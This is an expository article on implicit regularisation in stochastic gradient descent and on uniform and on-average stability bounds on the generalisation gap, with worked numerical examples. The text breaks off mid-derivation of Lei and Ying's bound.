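# Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent and generalisation bounds that depend on training time

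## Stochastic gradient descent, epochs and the generalisation gap

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. It starts from initial parameter values and calculates how the error on one example or a small batch would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then takes a small step that reduces the error, and repeats the process, often millions of times. The networks frequently have far more parameters than training examples. They could memorise the training set and fail on new data, yet they often predict it well.

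Work on implicit regularisation tries to explain generalisation through SGD itself. Many parameter settings fit the training data, but SGD reaches only some of them, and those may be simple in a way that helps on new examples. A separate family of theorems bounds how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data, in terms of how long SGD ran.

### The update and the epoch

Write w for the list of all parameters, z for one example (an input with its correct output) and f(w; z) for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model with parameters w does on z. The training set holds n examples. At step t, SGD picks one of them, zᵢ, and computes

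wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇f(wₜ; zᵢ).

The gradient ∇f lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, which is why the update has a minus sign. The step size η, also called the learning rate, multiplies the gradient. Practitioners often lower it during training, and it is then written ηₜ. In practice, SGD usually averages the gradient over a batch of, say, 100 examples, which makes each step less noisy but requires more computation.

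The examples are commonly picked in one of two ways. Sampling with replacement draws one at random at each step, regardless of earlier draws. Sampling without replacement shuffles the training set and works through it in order. An epoch is one pass over the n examples, so K epochs with one example per step make T = nK steps. With 50,000 examples, ten epochs take 500,000 single-example steps, or 5,000 steps with batches of 100. Under sampling with replacement, "epoch" is a loose term, because n random draws miss about 37% of the examples. The choice between the two schemes does not always matter, since Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved generalisation bounds that hold for both.

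### Risk, gap and excess risk

The empirical risk is the average loss on the training examples, Rₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ f(w; zᵢ). The population risk R(w) is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. Computing R exactly requires knowing that distribution, so experimenters estimate it by the loss on test examples held out of training. The generalisation gap is R(w) − Rₙ(w). The excess risk is R(w) − R(w*), where w* is the best model in the chosen family.

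A model can have a small generalisation gap and still perform badly. Suppose the task is to sort pictures into ten equally common classes, and let risk be the fraction of mistakes. Model A outputs "cat" for every picture. It is wrong on 90% of the training pictures and 90% of new ones, so its gap is zero. Model B makes no mistakes on the training pictures and is wrong on 8% of new ones, so it is the better model even though its gap is 8 percentage points. If the best available model is wrong on 5% of new pictures, the excess risk is 85 percentage points for A and 3 for B.

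A bound on the gap is only useful alongside a low training loss. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, separate bounds on the gap from bounds on the error itself. Adding the training error turns a gap bound into an error bound, but an error bound can't always be turned into a gap bound. They call a bound vacuous if it would hold whatever the model did, such as a guarantee that the error rate is at most 100%.

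The effect of long training is easier to see after splitting the excess risk, along the lines of Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*:

R(w) − R(w*) = [R(w) − Rₙ(w)] + [Rₙ(w) − Rₙ(w*)] + [Rₙ(w*) − R(w*)].

The first bracket is the generalisation gap. The second compares the trained model with w* on the training set, and further epochs normally lower it. The third averages to zero over random training sets because w* does not depend on which examples were drawn. Extra epochs therefore help on average as long as they lower the second bracket by more than they raise the first.

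### Conditions on the loss

Theorems about SGD make assumptions about the shape of the loss, and four of these are common. In the formulas, u and v are any two parameter settings and the bars denote length.

| Condition | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | The graph never dips below any of its tangents, so every flat point is a global minimum | f(u) ≥ f(v) + ∇f(v)·(u − v) |
| Strongly convex, constant γ > 0 | The graph also curves upwards at least as fast as a fixed bowl, so there is only one minimum | f(u) ≥ f(v) + ∇f(v)·(u − v) + (γ/2)‖u − v‖² |
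| Lipschitz, constant L | The gradient never exceeds a fixed size, so one step moves the parameters by at most ηL | ‖∇f(u)‖ ≤ L |
| Smooth, constant β | The gradient changes only gradually as the parameters move | ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ |

For a model with one parameter w, the loss (w − y)²/2 has gradient w − y, so it is smooth with β = 1 and strongly convex with γ = 1. It is not Lipschitz, because the size of the gradient grows without limit as w moves away from y. A theorem that assumes a Lipschitz constant L therefore covers this loss only if w stays within a fixed range.

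The training loss of a neural network is generally not convex. Swapping two hidden units together with all their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but the weights halfway between the two settings generally give a different function with a higher loss, which could not happen if the loss were convex. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output max(0, x), are also not smooth, because that function has a kink at zero. Most of the clean theorems are therefore about simpler models than the ones people want to understand, and experiments are needed to show how much carries over.

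### Many ways to fit the same data

A linear model with parameters w₁ and w₂, trained on the single input (1, 2) with correct output 5, fits that example exactly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The solutions (w₁, w₂) form a line that includes (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−5, 5). For the new input (2, 1), these three solutions predict 4, 10 and −5. All three have zero training loss, so the training loss cannot be used to choose between them.

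Large networks are in the same position. Each training example adds one equation, which typically removes one dimension from the set of solutions. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that with p parameters, n examples and p greater than n, the settings of zero loss generically form a smooth surface of dimension p − n, if there are any. ("Generically" here means possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data.) A network with a million parameters and 50,000 examples would have a solution surface of 950,000 dimensions. The theorem assumes that the network's output varies smoothly with its parameters and is a single number for each example. To guarantee that solutions exist, Cooper also assumes that the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples.

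Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks*, went further and wrote solutions down explicitly, without running gradient descent. Their construction relies on a severe assumption, that the inputs have more coordinates than there are examples. For pictures of 784 pixels, that means at most 783 pictures. They also found that added depth can make it harder for gradient descent to reach the solutions they had constructed. Existence proofs of this kind show that a network can fit the data, but not which solution training finds or how that solution performs on new data.

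### Explicit and implicit regularisation

The traditional way to choose among solutions is to add a penalty. Ridge regression, for example, minimises the squared error plus a multiple λ of the squared length of w. In the two-parameter example, with a factor of one half on both terms, the minimiser is 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2). As λ shrinks to zero, the minimiser approaches (1, 2), the shortest exact solution.

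Gradient descent from w = 0 reaches the same point with no penalty. Every gradient in this problem is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the parameters can only move along that direction, and the only exact solution on that line is (1, 2). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the general version for linear least squares with infinitely small steps. Zhao defines implicit regularisation as a preference among solutions that comes from the algorithm, the starting point, the way the parameters enter the model and the path of training, and warns that this definition does not guarantee the preference is a good one. If the true rule in the example were (5, 0), the shortest solution, (1, 2), would be wrong.

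In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) represent the implicit regularisation of a training procedure as an explicit penalty. They estimate a function of the parameters such that minimising the loss plus that function gives the same result as applying the procedure to the loss alone. Their method recovers the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for gradient descent with early stopping. They also note that rigorous analysis is mostly limited to simple settings, such as shallow or linear networks. For deep networks, the broader idea that training procedures implicitly regularise remains largely unproved. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) conjecture that having more parameters than necessary lets gradient methods find exact fits, and that these methods implicitly regularise as they do so.

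For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with one hidden layer and varied the number of hidden units. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), with every picture reduced to 100 pixels. They trained using SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and no explicit regularisation. On MNIST, 32 units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as they added more, although on the textbook view the extra units could only add room for overfitting and test error should have started to rise. The generalisation gap did not grow even once the weights outnumbered the training examples.

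To rule out the possibility that bigger networks did better only because they could better express the true rule, the researchers relabelled the data so that a small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, matched every label exactly. Test error still fell as the networks grew past that size. Assigning random labels to 5% of the examples did not cause significant overfitting either.

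They proposed that training tends to find solutions of low complexity, probably measured by the size of the weights. They argued by analogy with matrix factorisation. If the hidden units only pass on weighted sums, the network multiplies its input by a product of two matrices. Limiting the number of hidden units limits the rank of that product, but limiting the sum of the squared entries of the two matrices also controls complexity, however many units there are.

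The experiments are good evidence that network size was not what limited overfitting. The case for weight size is much weaker because it rests on the analogy. Neyshabur and his co-authors also asserted, without measuring it, that the vast majority of zero-error solutions for a large network would overfit badly. In one of their checks, conjugate gradient descent on the full training set, which has no sampling noise, behaved almost identically to SGD, so the randomness of SGD was not needed to produce the preference in these networks.

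### Bounds on a class and bounds on an algorithm

Classical learning theory bounds the generalisation gap for every model in a class at once, so the guarantee holds whichever model training returns. The bounds depend on a measure of how rich the class is, such as the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way using two labels. Rademacher complexity measures how closely, on average, the best-fitting model in the class can match random plus and minus signs assigned to a sample.

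The simplest bound of this type shows the difficulty. For a class of M classifiers, as Zhao derives, with probability at least 1 − δ every one of them has a gap of at most

√[(ln 2M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The bound can be applied to the MNIST networks from 2014. A network with 100 input pixels, 32 hidden units and ten outputs has 3,520 weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, there are 2 to the power 112,640 possible networks, and with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 the bound is about 0.88. A network with no training errors could therefore still have an error rate of 88%. With 64 hidden units the bound is 1.25, which is vacuous. Measured test error, however, fell as the networks grew.

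Counting parameters is crude. Zhao gives the example of classifiers that output the sign of sin(ax), which have one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension. But finer measures of the whole class still cover every network with the given architecture, including those that SGD would never reach, some of which only memorise. Networks can fit even random labels. A class-wide bound also takes the same value for every training method, so it cannot reflect any benefit from SGD.

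The alternative is to bound the gap for one algorithm. Hardt and colleagues did this for SGD through uniform stability, a limit on how much the loss on any example can change when one training example is replaced. Their bounds must be what they call "algorithm specific", because an arbitrary procedure that takes more steps than there are examples could store the training set.

Earlier guarantees for SGD covered only a single pass. In the first epoch without replacement, each example is independent of the current parameters, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk R, and SGD is in effect minimising R directly. From the second epoch on, the parameters already depend on the example, so its gradient is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. Bounds for several epochs therefore need a different argument, and many grow with the number of steps. This growth does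 not by itself show that the generalisation gap grows, because the bound may only be getting looser.

The two remaining questions about SGD are which of the many solutions it selects and how far the generalisation gap can grow with the number of epochs.

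## The stability bound and why it grows with training time

One way to limit how far the generalisation gap can grow over many epochs is to limit how much any single training example can affect the model that SGD produces. If a model has memorised an example, its loss on that example would have been much higher had the training set not contained it. If no single example makes much difference, the training loss should be close to the loss on new data. Hardt and colleagues used this idea to derive bounds that include the number and size of the steps but not the number of parameters. How fast these bounds grow with training time depends on the shape of the loss.

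### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, defined the measure of sensitivity behind these bounds. Write A(S) for the parameters that a training algorithm A returns on the training set S. The algorithm has uniform stability ε if

E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

for every example z and every pair of training sets S and S′ that differ in one example. The expectation averages over the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order in which SGD picks examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff did not need this average because they considered only deterministic algorithms. They also removed an example where the definition above replaces one. Replacing an example amounts to removing it and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most twice as much.

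Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model has ε = 0. An algorithm that builds a lookup table, with the stored answer for every training input and a wrong answer for every other input, has ε = 1.

The condition is very strict because it covers every pair of training sets, including sets with nonsensical labels. Suppose a training procedure fits any labels exactly, as large networks can, and two training sets differ only in the label of one photograph, which is "cat" in the first set and "dog" in the second. The network outputs "cat" for the photograph after training on the first set and "dog" after training on the second. Its loss on the "cat" example goes from 0 to 1, so ε = 1. Uniform stability therefore cannot give a useful bound for any run long enough to fit arbitrary labels, even if the actual labels are sensible and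 the test error is low. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) makes the more general criticism that uniform stability does not depend on the data distribution.

Bousquet and Elisseeff had already concluded that a stable algorithm must depart significantly from minimising the training error. Their main examples were methods with an explicit penalty, such as support vector machines and regularised least squares. For these methods, they proved that ε is at most a constant divided by λn, where λ is the weight of the penalty.

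They also found that uniform stability is useless for a deterministic classifier if the loss only records right or wrong, because ε is 1 if changing one training example can ever flip a prediction and 0 otherwise. They therefore worked with a continuous loss. The SGD theorems also need a loss with bounded gradients, so they bound the gap in that loss and not directly the gap in the percentage of mistakes.

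### Why stability bounds the gap

The proof swaps one training example for a new one. Draw a training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ) and an extra example z′, all independently from the same distribution. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set with z′ in place of zᵢ. The model A(S) is trained without z′, so its expected loss on z′ equals its expected population risk.

For the training loss, compare zᵢ in S with z′ in S⁽ⁱ⁾. Each is the i-th example of its own training set, and both come from the same distribution. Exchanging them changes no average, so

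E f(A(S); zᵢ) = E f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′).

Averaging over all n positions and subtracting from the population risk gives

E[R(A(S)) − Rₙ(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ E[f(A(S); z′) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′)].

Each term on the right compares two models on the same example, and the models' training sets differ in only one entry. If A has uniform stability ε, each term is at most ε, so the expected gap is too. The argument does not depend on the number of parameters or on the set of models that A could have returned.

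### Two runs that differ in one example

To find ε for SGD, Hardt and colleagues compare two runs, one on S and one on S′, with the same starting point and the same sequence of random picks. Let dₜ be the distance between the two parameter vectors after t steps, so d₀ = 0. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, the two final models differ in loss by at most L times d_T on any example, so a bound on the expected value of d_T is enough to bound ε.

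At each step, SGD picks the differing example with probability 1/n. When it does, the two runs follow the gradients of different examples. Each run moves by at most ηₜL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2ηₜL. When SGD picks any other example, both runs use the same example but compute its gradient at different points, so the distance can still change.

A loss with one parameter shows how. If the loss is the bowl βw²/2, a step multiplies w by 1 − ηβ. It multiplies the distance between two runs by the size of the same factor, which is at most 1 as long as η ≤ 2/β. If the loss is the upside-down bowl −βw²/2, the factor is 1 + ηβ, and two runs on either side of the peak move apart faster and faster. Hardt and colleagues proved corresponding limits for any number of parameters:

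| Loss | Step size | One step on the same example multiplies the distance by |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | any η | at most 1 + ηβ |
| Smooth and convex | η ≤ 2/β | at most 1 |
| Smooth and strongly convex | η ≤ 1/β | at most 1 − ηγ |

The first row follows from the definition of smoothness. The gradients at two points a distance d apart differ by at most βd, so a step adds at most ηβd to the distance.

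For the second row, let v and w be the two parameter vectors and g the difference between their gradients. The squared distance after the step is

‖v − w‖² − 2η g·(v − w) + η²‖g‖².

For a smooth convex loss, g·(v − w) is at least ‖g‖²/β. The last two terms therefore add up to at most −η(2/β − η)‖g‖², which is never positive when η ≤ 2/β.

The third row comes from applying the same inequality to the loss minus the quadratic (γ/2)‖w‖². Hardt and colleagues' lemma has the weaker factor 1 − ηβγ/(β + γ), although their theorem uses 1 − ηγ. The stronger factor is correct and follows from their proof if one keeps a term they drop and uses ‖g‖ ≥ γ‖v − w‖.

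### Convex losses

For a convex loss, only the steps on the differing example can push the runs apart. Such a step comes up with probability 1/n and adds at most 2ηₜL, so the expected distance grows by at most 2ηₜL/n per step. Adding up T steps and multiplying by L gives

ε ≤ (2L²/n) Σ ηₜ.

The total step length is the sum of the step sizes. Multiplied by L, it is the furthest the parameters can travel during training. The stability bound grows with training time because it covers the case where every step on the differing example pushes the two runs apart in the same direction and nothing brings them back together.

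With a constant step size η, the step sizes sum to ηnK after K epochs, and the bound becomes 2L²ηK. If L = 1, η = 0.1 and losses lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.2 after one epoch and 1 after five, at which point it is vacuous. The number of examples n cancels out because, with more data, SGD is less likely to pick the differing example at each step, but an epoch takes proportionally more steps. For the bound to shrink as n grows at a fixed number of epochs, the step size must shrink too. With n = 50,000, L = 1 and η = 1/√n ≈ 0.0045, ten epochs give a bound of 0.09.

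*High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) gives a version of the proof that also covers batches. The bound depends on the total step size applied to the differing example. In a batch of k examples, each example receives a share η/k of the step, and under shuffling it appears once per epoch. Batches of 100 with η = 0.1 therefore give a bound of 0.002K after K epochs, which becomes vacuous only at epoch 500. The improvement comes from taking 500 steps per epoch instead of 50,000, and it disappears if the step size rises in proportion to the batch size.

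### Strongly convex losses

A strongly convex loss has unlimited gradients far from its minimum. Hardt and colleagues therefore keep the parameters inside a bounded region, moving them back to its nearest point whenever a step leaves it. This projection never increases the distance between two runs, and L becomes the largest gradient inside the region. With a constant step size, the expected distance satisfies

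E dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηγ) E dₜ + 2ηL/n.

Each step adds at most 2ηL/n on average and removes at least ηγ times the current distance. The two amounts cancel at a distance of 2L/(γn), so the expected distance can never pass that value. Multiplying by L gives

ε ≤ 2L²/(γn),

which contains neither the number of steps nor the step size. With n = 50,000, L = 1 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.004 however long SGD runs. For steps that shrink as 1/(γt), Hardt and colleagues obtain (2L² + βρ)/(γn), where ρ is the largest possible loss.

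Strong convexity usually comes from adding a ridge penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² to a convex loss, which makes γ at least μ. This bound is therefore mostly about explicit regularisation. The penalty cannot be too weak, because the bound reaches 1 when γ falls to 0.00004, but a stronger penalty moves the solution further from the best fit to the data.

### Non-convex losses

Without convexity, steps on shared examples can also drive the runs apart. If the step size is constant, the recursion is

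E dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηβ) E dₜ + 2ηL/n,

and its solution grows exponentially:

E d_T ≤ (2L/(βn)) [(1 + ηβ)^T − 1].

With η = 0.1, β = 1, L = 1 and n = 50,000, the distance can grow by 10% at every step. The bound passes 1 after 107 steps, about 0.2% of the first epoch. In Hardt and colleagues' experiments on networks trained with constant step sizes, the distance grew more slowly than linearly.

They improve the bound by using the fact that SGD usually meets the differing example late. Until then the two runs are identical and the distance is exactly zero. The chance that SGD picks the example within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, for any t₀ up to n. If that happens, the proof assumes the worst possible change in loss, which is 1. Otherwise the distance starts growing only after step t₀. Together,

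ε ≤ t₀/n + L · E[d_T, given that the distance is still zero at step t₀].

With constant steps and the numbers above, the best t₀ lies about 17 steps before the end of the run, and the bound is roughly T/n, the fraction of the first epoch that SGD has completed. The bound is therefore vacuous by the end of that epoch.

Hardt and colleagues therefore let the steps shrink, with ηₜ ≤ c/t for some constant c. A step on a shared example then multiplies the distance by at most 1 + βc/t. A separation that arises at step t can grow by a factor of at most (T/t)^(βc) by the end, which is a power of T and no longer an exponential. Adding up the separations that arise after t₀ gives

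ε ≤ t₀/n + [2L²/(β(n − 1))] (T/t₀)^(βc).

A larger t₀ raises the first term and lowers the second. The best choice is roughly t₀ = (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) T^(βc/(βc+1)), which leads to the theorem:

ε ≤ [(1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)] (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) T^(βc/(βc+1)).

Ignoring constants, this is T^(βc/(βc+1))/n. For c = 1, β = 1 and 100 epochs, or 5 million steps, t₀ is about 3,160, which is about 6% of the first epoch. Each of the two terms is about 0.063, so the bound is about 0.13. With β = 10, the bound is about 29. The table compares the theorems for n = 50,000, L = 1 and one example per step. Losses are between 0 and 1 except in the strongly convex row.

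| Loss and step size | 1 epoch | 10 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, η = 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Convex, ηₜ = 1/t | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| Strongly convex, γ = 0.01, constant η | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Non-convex, β = 1, ηₜ = 1/t | 0.013 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Non-convex, β = 10, ηₜ = 1/t | 0.44 | 3.6 | 29 |

At β = 1, the non-convex bound stays below 1 for about 6,250 epochs, but at β = 10 it exceeds 1 during the third epoch. For K epochs on n training examples, the bound is proportional to K^(βc/(βc+1)) / n^(1/(βc+1)), so in the second case, where βc = 10, doubling the training set lowers it by only 6%. The bound vanishes as n grows only if the number of steps grows more slowly than n^(1+1/(βc)).

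The guarantee for 100 epochs at β = 1 is weaker than it looks because SGD with step sizes of c/t does most of its moving in the first epoch. The step sizes sum to about 11.4c over the first epoch's 50,000 steps, and half of that comes from the first 170 steps. Epochs 2 to 100 together add only about 4.6c, and the hundredth adds 0.01c. The theorem therefore gives little information about long training at the step sizes people use. At a constant step size of 0.1, the sum reaches 5,000 in one epoch. With steps of 1/t, SGD would need about e^5000 steps to reach the same total.

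The argument that SGD is likely to encounter the differing example late also depends on SGD using few examples at a time. Gradient descent on the full training set uses that example at the first step, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it on non-convex losses. Yet when Neyshabur and colleagues trained their small networks with a full-batch method, the results were almost identical to those of SGD. Encountering each example late therefore cannot explain the small generalisation gap in those networks.

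### Balancing fit against stability over several passes

A small gap is easy to get by barely training. For convex losses, Hardt and colleagues therefore combined the stability bound with a bound on the optimisation error, the expected difference between the model's empirical risk and the lowest empirical risk possible. The population risk satisfies

E R(w) ≤ E[lowest empirical risk] + optimisation error + ε.

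The minimiser on a sample fits that sample at least as well as the best model w* does, so the lowest empirical risk is on average no higher than the population risk of w*. The excess risk is therefore at most the optimisation error plus ε.

For the optimisation error they used a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin about the average of all the parameter vectors along the run. If the starting point lies within a distance D of a minimiser, the error is at most D²/(2Tη) + L²η/2. Averaging also halves the stability bound, to TL²η/n, because a late step affects only a few of the vectors in the average. A larger step size lowers the first part of the optimisation error but raises everything else. With the best constant step size, K epochs give

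excess risk ≤ (DL/√n) √(2 + 1/K).

The square root falls from 1.73 at one epoch towards 1.41 as the number of epochs grows. More epochs therefore improve the bound, but only slightly, and only if the step size falls as K rises. For n = 50,000 and D = L = 1 the formulas give:

| Epochs | Best step size | Total step length | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | 129 | 0.0077 |
| 10 | 0.00031 | 154 | 0.0065 |
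| 100 | 0.000032 | 158 | 0.0063 |

The total step length over 100 epochs is only about a fifth greater than over one epoch. The result shows that repeated passes can be safe when the steps are small enough, but it does not apply to longer training with a fixed step size.

The older single-pass analysis gives a bound of DL/√n, or 0.0045 in this example, which is better than any entry in the table. But the new bound is measured from the lowest empirical risk, which can be well below the lowest population risk. When it is, the multi-epoch guarantee is stronger than the table suggests.

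### Weight decay, dropout and fast training

Hardt and colleagues used the same recursion to explain several common training techniques. Weight decay multiplies the parameters by 1 − ημ at each step, which has the same effect as a ridge penalty of weight μ. It also shrinks the distance between the two runs, so the factor for a step on a shared example falls from 1 + ηβ to 1 + η(β − μ), and β − μ can replace β in the bounds. In the non-convex example, where β = 10, setting μ = 9 would lower the bound from 29 to 0.13. But a penalty that large would dominate the training loss, and a more typical value, such as 0.0005, would leave the bound at 29.

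Dropout switches off random units during training. Hardt and colleagues model it as setting part of the gradient to zero, which multiplies the gradient's expected length by a factor s < 1. A step on the differing example then pushes the runs apart by at most 2sηL on average, and the convex bound shrinks by the same factor. This simplifies dropout, because switching off a unit also changes the gradients of the weights that stay active. Gradient clipping, which caps the length of each gradient, limits L directly.

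Hardt and colleagues' broadest conclusion was that "fast training time by itself is sufficient to prevent overfitting". They suggested that practitioners design networks on which SGD converges quickly, and choose the settings that reach a low training error first. But time in the convex theorem means the sum of the step sizes, so taking half as many steps of twice the size leaves the bound unchanged, as long as the step size η stays below 2/β. The theorems also do not show how to build a model that reaches a low training loss quickly. Hardt and colleagues acknowledged that justifying their rule for choosing settings would require lower bounds on the generalisation gap.

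### From averages to a single run

The swapping proof bounds the gap averaged over training sets and SGD's random picks, but a practitioner has one training set and one run. The average could be small even when individual gaps are large, because positive and negative gaps can cancel. Markov's inequality is the simplest way to turn an average into a probability, but Feldman and Vondrák (2018) pointed out in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that it doesn't apply here because the gap can be negative. Hardt and colleagues left high-probability bounds as an open problem.

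Bousquet and Elisseeff had earlier proved a high-probability bound for deterministic algorithms. If an algorithm is ε-stable and trained on n examples, replacing one example changes the generalisation gap by at most about 2ε + 1/n. A general inequality for functions of many independent variables then limits random fluctuations in the gap to about √n times that amount. This limit shrinks like 1/√n if ε is about 1/n. But in the best trade-off between fit and stability for convex SGD, ε is about 1/√n, so the limit does not shrink with more data.

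Feldman and Vondrák improved the dependence on ε twice. Their 2019 proof repeatedly splits the dataset into blocks and narrows the range of the loss, which leaves only logarithmic factors. The last column below gives the values of the explicit formulas from the theorems and proofs for ε = 1/√n, n = 50,000, a 5% chance of failure and losses between 0 and 1.

| Bound | Main terms | Rate when ε = 1/√n | Value at n = 50,000 |
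|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | ε√n + 1/√n | constant | 4.9 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √ε + 1/√n | 1/n^(1/4) | 1.7 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ε (log n)² + 1/√n | (log n)²/√n | 83 |

All three values are vacuous, and the bound with the best rate gives the largest one. The bounds improve in how they scale with n, and Feldman and Vondrák did not try to make the constants small. *Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms* (2019) simplifies the proof and improves the result, but its lower bound does not settle whether the improved result is the best possible.

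For convex losses, Feldman and Vondrák handle the randomness of SGD separately, by bounding the total step size of the updates that use any one example. Shuffling uses every example equally often, so it leaves the stability bound unchanged. Sampling with replacement uses some examples more than others by chance, which increases the bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

The non-convex theorem is harder to extend in this way because it relies on SGD meeting the differing example late, which is true only on average over the picks. In an individual run, SGD may meet that example at the first step. Combining the theorem with the 2019 bound gives a guarantee that holds for most training sets, but still only on average over the picks. These high-probability bounds all increase with ε, so they give no useful guarantee for a run once its bound on ε reaches 1.

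## Stability bounds that use the data, the loss or the network

The bounds based on uniform stability assume the worst possible training set and the largest possible gradient. The swapping proof needs only an average over training sets drawn from the actual distribution, and later work bounds that average directly.

An algorithm has on-average stability ε if, for every position i,

E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z)] ≤ ε.

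Here S and z come from the data distribution, and S⁽ⁱ⁾ is S with z in place of its i-th example. The difference is the extra loss on z when z is missing from the training set. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, a network that fits all its training labels but gets 8% of new examples wrong has an average loss on z of 0.08 without z in the training set and 0 with it. Its on-average stability is therefore 0.08. Its uniform stability is 1 if it can also fit arbitrary labels.

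This average is the generalisation gap written differently, so the definition explains nothing by itself. The difficult part is bounding the average using properties of SGD, and most of the resulting bounds still grow with training time.

### Starting point and gradient noise

Kuzborskij and Lampert, in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, bounded on-average stability for a single pass without replacement. For convex losses and steps ηₜ = c/√t, their bound is of order

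√(c(R(w₁) − R*)) · T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n,

where w₁ is the starting point, R* is the lowest possible population risk and σ² limits the variance of the gradient across examples. The uniform bound for the same steps is of order √T/n. After one epoch with n = 50,000, and ignoring constants, √T/n is 0.0045 and T^(1/4)/n is 0.0003. The smaller value requires almost noiseless gradients, because otherwise the second term dominates and the rate is the same as before.

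For non-convex losses and step sizes of c/t, the bound has the same form as Hardt and colleagues' theorem, but with κ in place of the smoothness constant β in the exponent. This κ depends on the curvature and risk at the starting point and on the gradient noise, and it is never much larger than β. Starting in a flat region with low risk therefore improves the guarantee. If the training loss also goes to zero, the gap after one full pass is of order 1/n.

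Kuzborskij and Lampert calculated this bound for a convolutional network with 18,000 parameters on MNIST and found it about ten times smaller than the uniform bound. But the theorem requires c to be at most 1/(4(2β ln T)²). With their estimate of β, about 1,692, that limit is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a run of 1,000 steps. They used c = 10⁻³, so the calculated values are not guarantees for that network.

The proof also relies on unbiased gradients. *Understanding Generalization Error of SGD in Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhou, Liang and Zhang, 2018) points out that these may not be available after the first pass. Its bound allows any number of passes over a non-convex loss, with step sizes of c/((t + 2) log(t + 2)) and c < 1/β. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most of order √(log T/(nδ)).

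The growth is so slow because the step sizes let the distance between two runs grow only as a power of log T, whereas steps of c/t allow a power of T. Going from 1 epoch to 100 raises √(log T) by 19% when n = 50,000. However, the step sizes sum to about 3.2c in the first epoch and only 0.35c over the next 99, so the guarantee covers almost unlimited training time only for runs that nearly stop moving after the first epoch.

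The bound also includes the variance of the gradients over the training set, which could explain why random labels lead to larger gaps. Zhou and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, a three-layer network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 (a standard image network with 18 layers) for CIFAR-10. In all three, the variance late in training rose with the fraction of random labels. This result is only loosely linked to the theorem, which uses a limit on the variance at every parameter setting, not just those reached late in training. Also, if the loss is smooth and non-negative, every gradient vanishes as the training loss goes to zero, whatever the labels. The late variance therefore depends on when training stops. The two neural networks were stopped at a training error below 0.2%.

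### Replacing the largest gradient with the training loss

Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the Lipschitz constant from the stability bound for convex, smooth and non-negative losses. Their proof averages over the data instead of taking the worst case.

As in the original convex proof, let dₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the distance between runs on S and S⁽ⁱ⁾, here with random picks with replacement. If η ≤ 2/β, the distance can grow only when SGD picks position i, which has probability 1/n. It then grows by at most η times the sum of two gradient lengths, one for zᵢ and one for its replacement. Each of these examples belongs to the training set of its own run, so the two lengths have the same expected value. This gives

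E dₜ₊₁⁽ⁱ⁾ ≤ E dₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ + (2η/n) E‖∇f(wₜ; zᵢ)‖.

At this point Hardt and colleagues replace the gradient length by L, because uniform stability has to hold for the worst possible zᵢ. Lei and Ying average over all n positions instead, which turns the last factor into the average gradient length on the training set:

(1/n) Σ ‖∇f(wₜ; zᵢ)‖ ≤ √(2βRₙ(wₜ)).

The inequality holds because a smooth loss that cannot go below zero must be nearly flat wherever it is nearly zero. More precisely, ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2βf. For the loss (w − y)²/2, where β = 1, the two sides are equal. Adding up the steps gives

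average over i of E d_T⁽ⁱ⁾ ≤ (2√(2β)/n) Σ η E√Rₙ(wₜ).

The parameters wₜ may depend on zᵢ in any way, so the argument works for any number of epochs. The distance between the runs now grows quickly only while the training loss is high.

Converting this distance into a difference in loss would normally bring L back. Lei and Ying avoid this by bounding the average squared distance, q². They prove that the expected gap is at most βq²/2 + q√(2βE Rₙ), where Rₙ is the final training loss. After K epochs,

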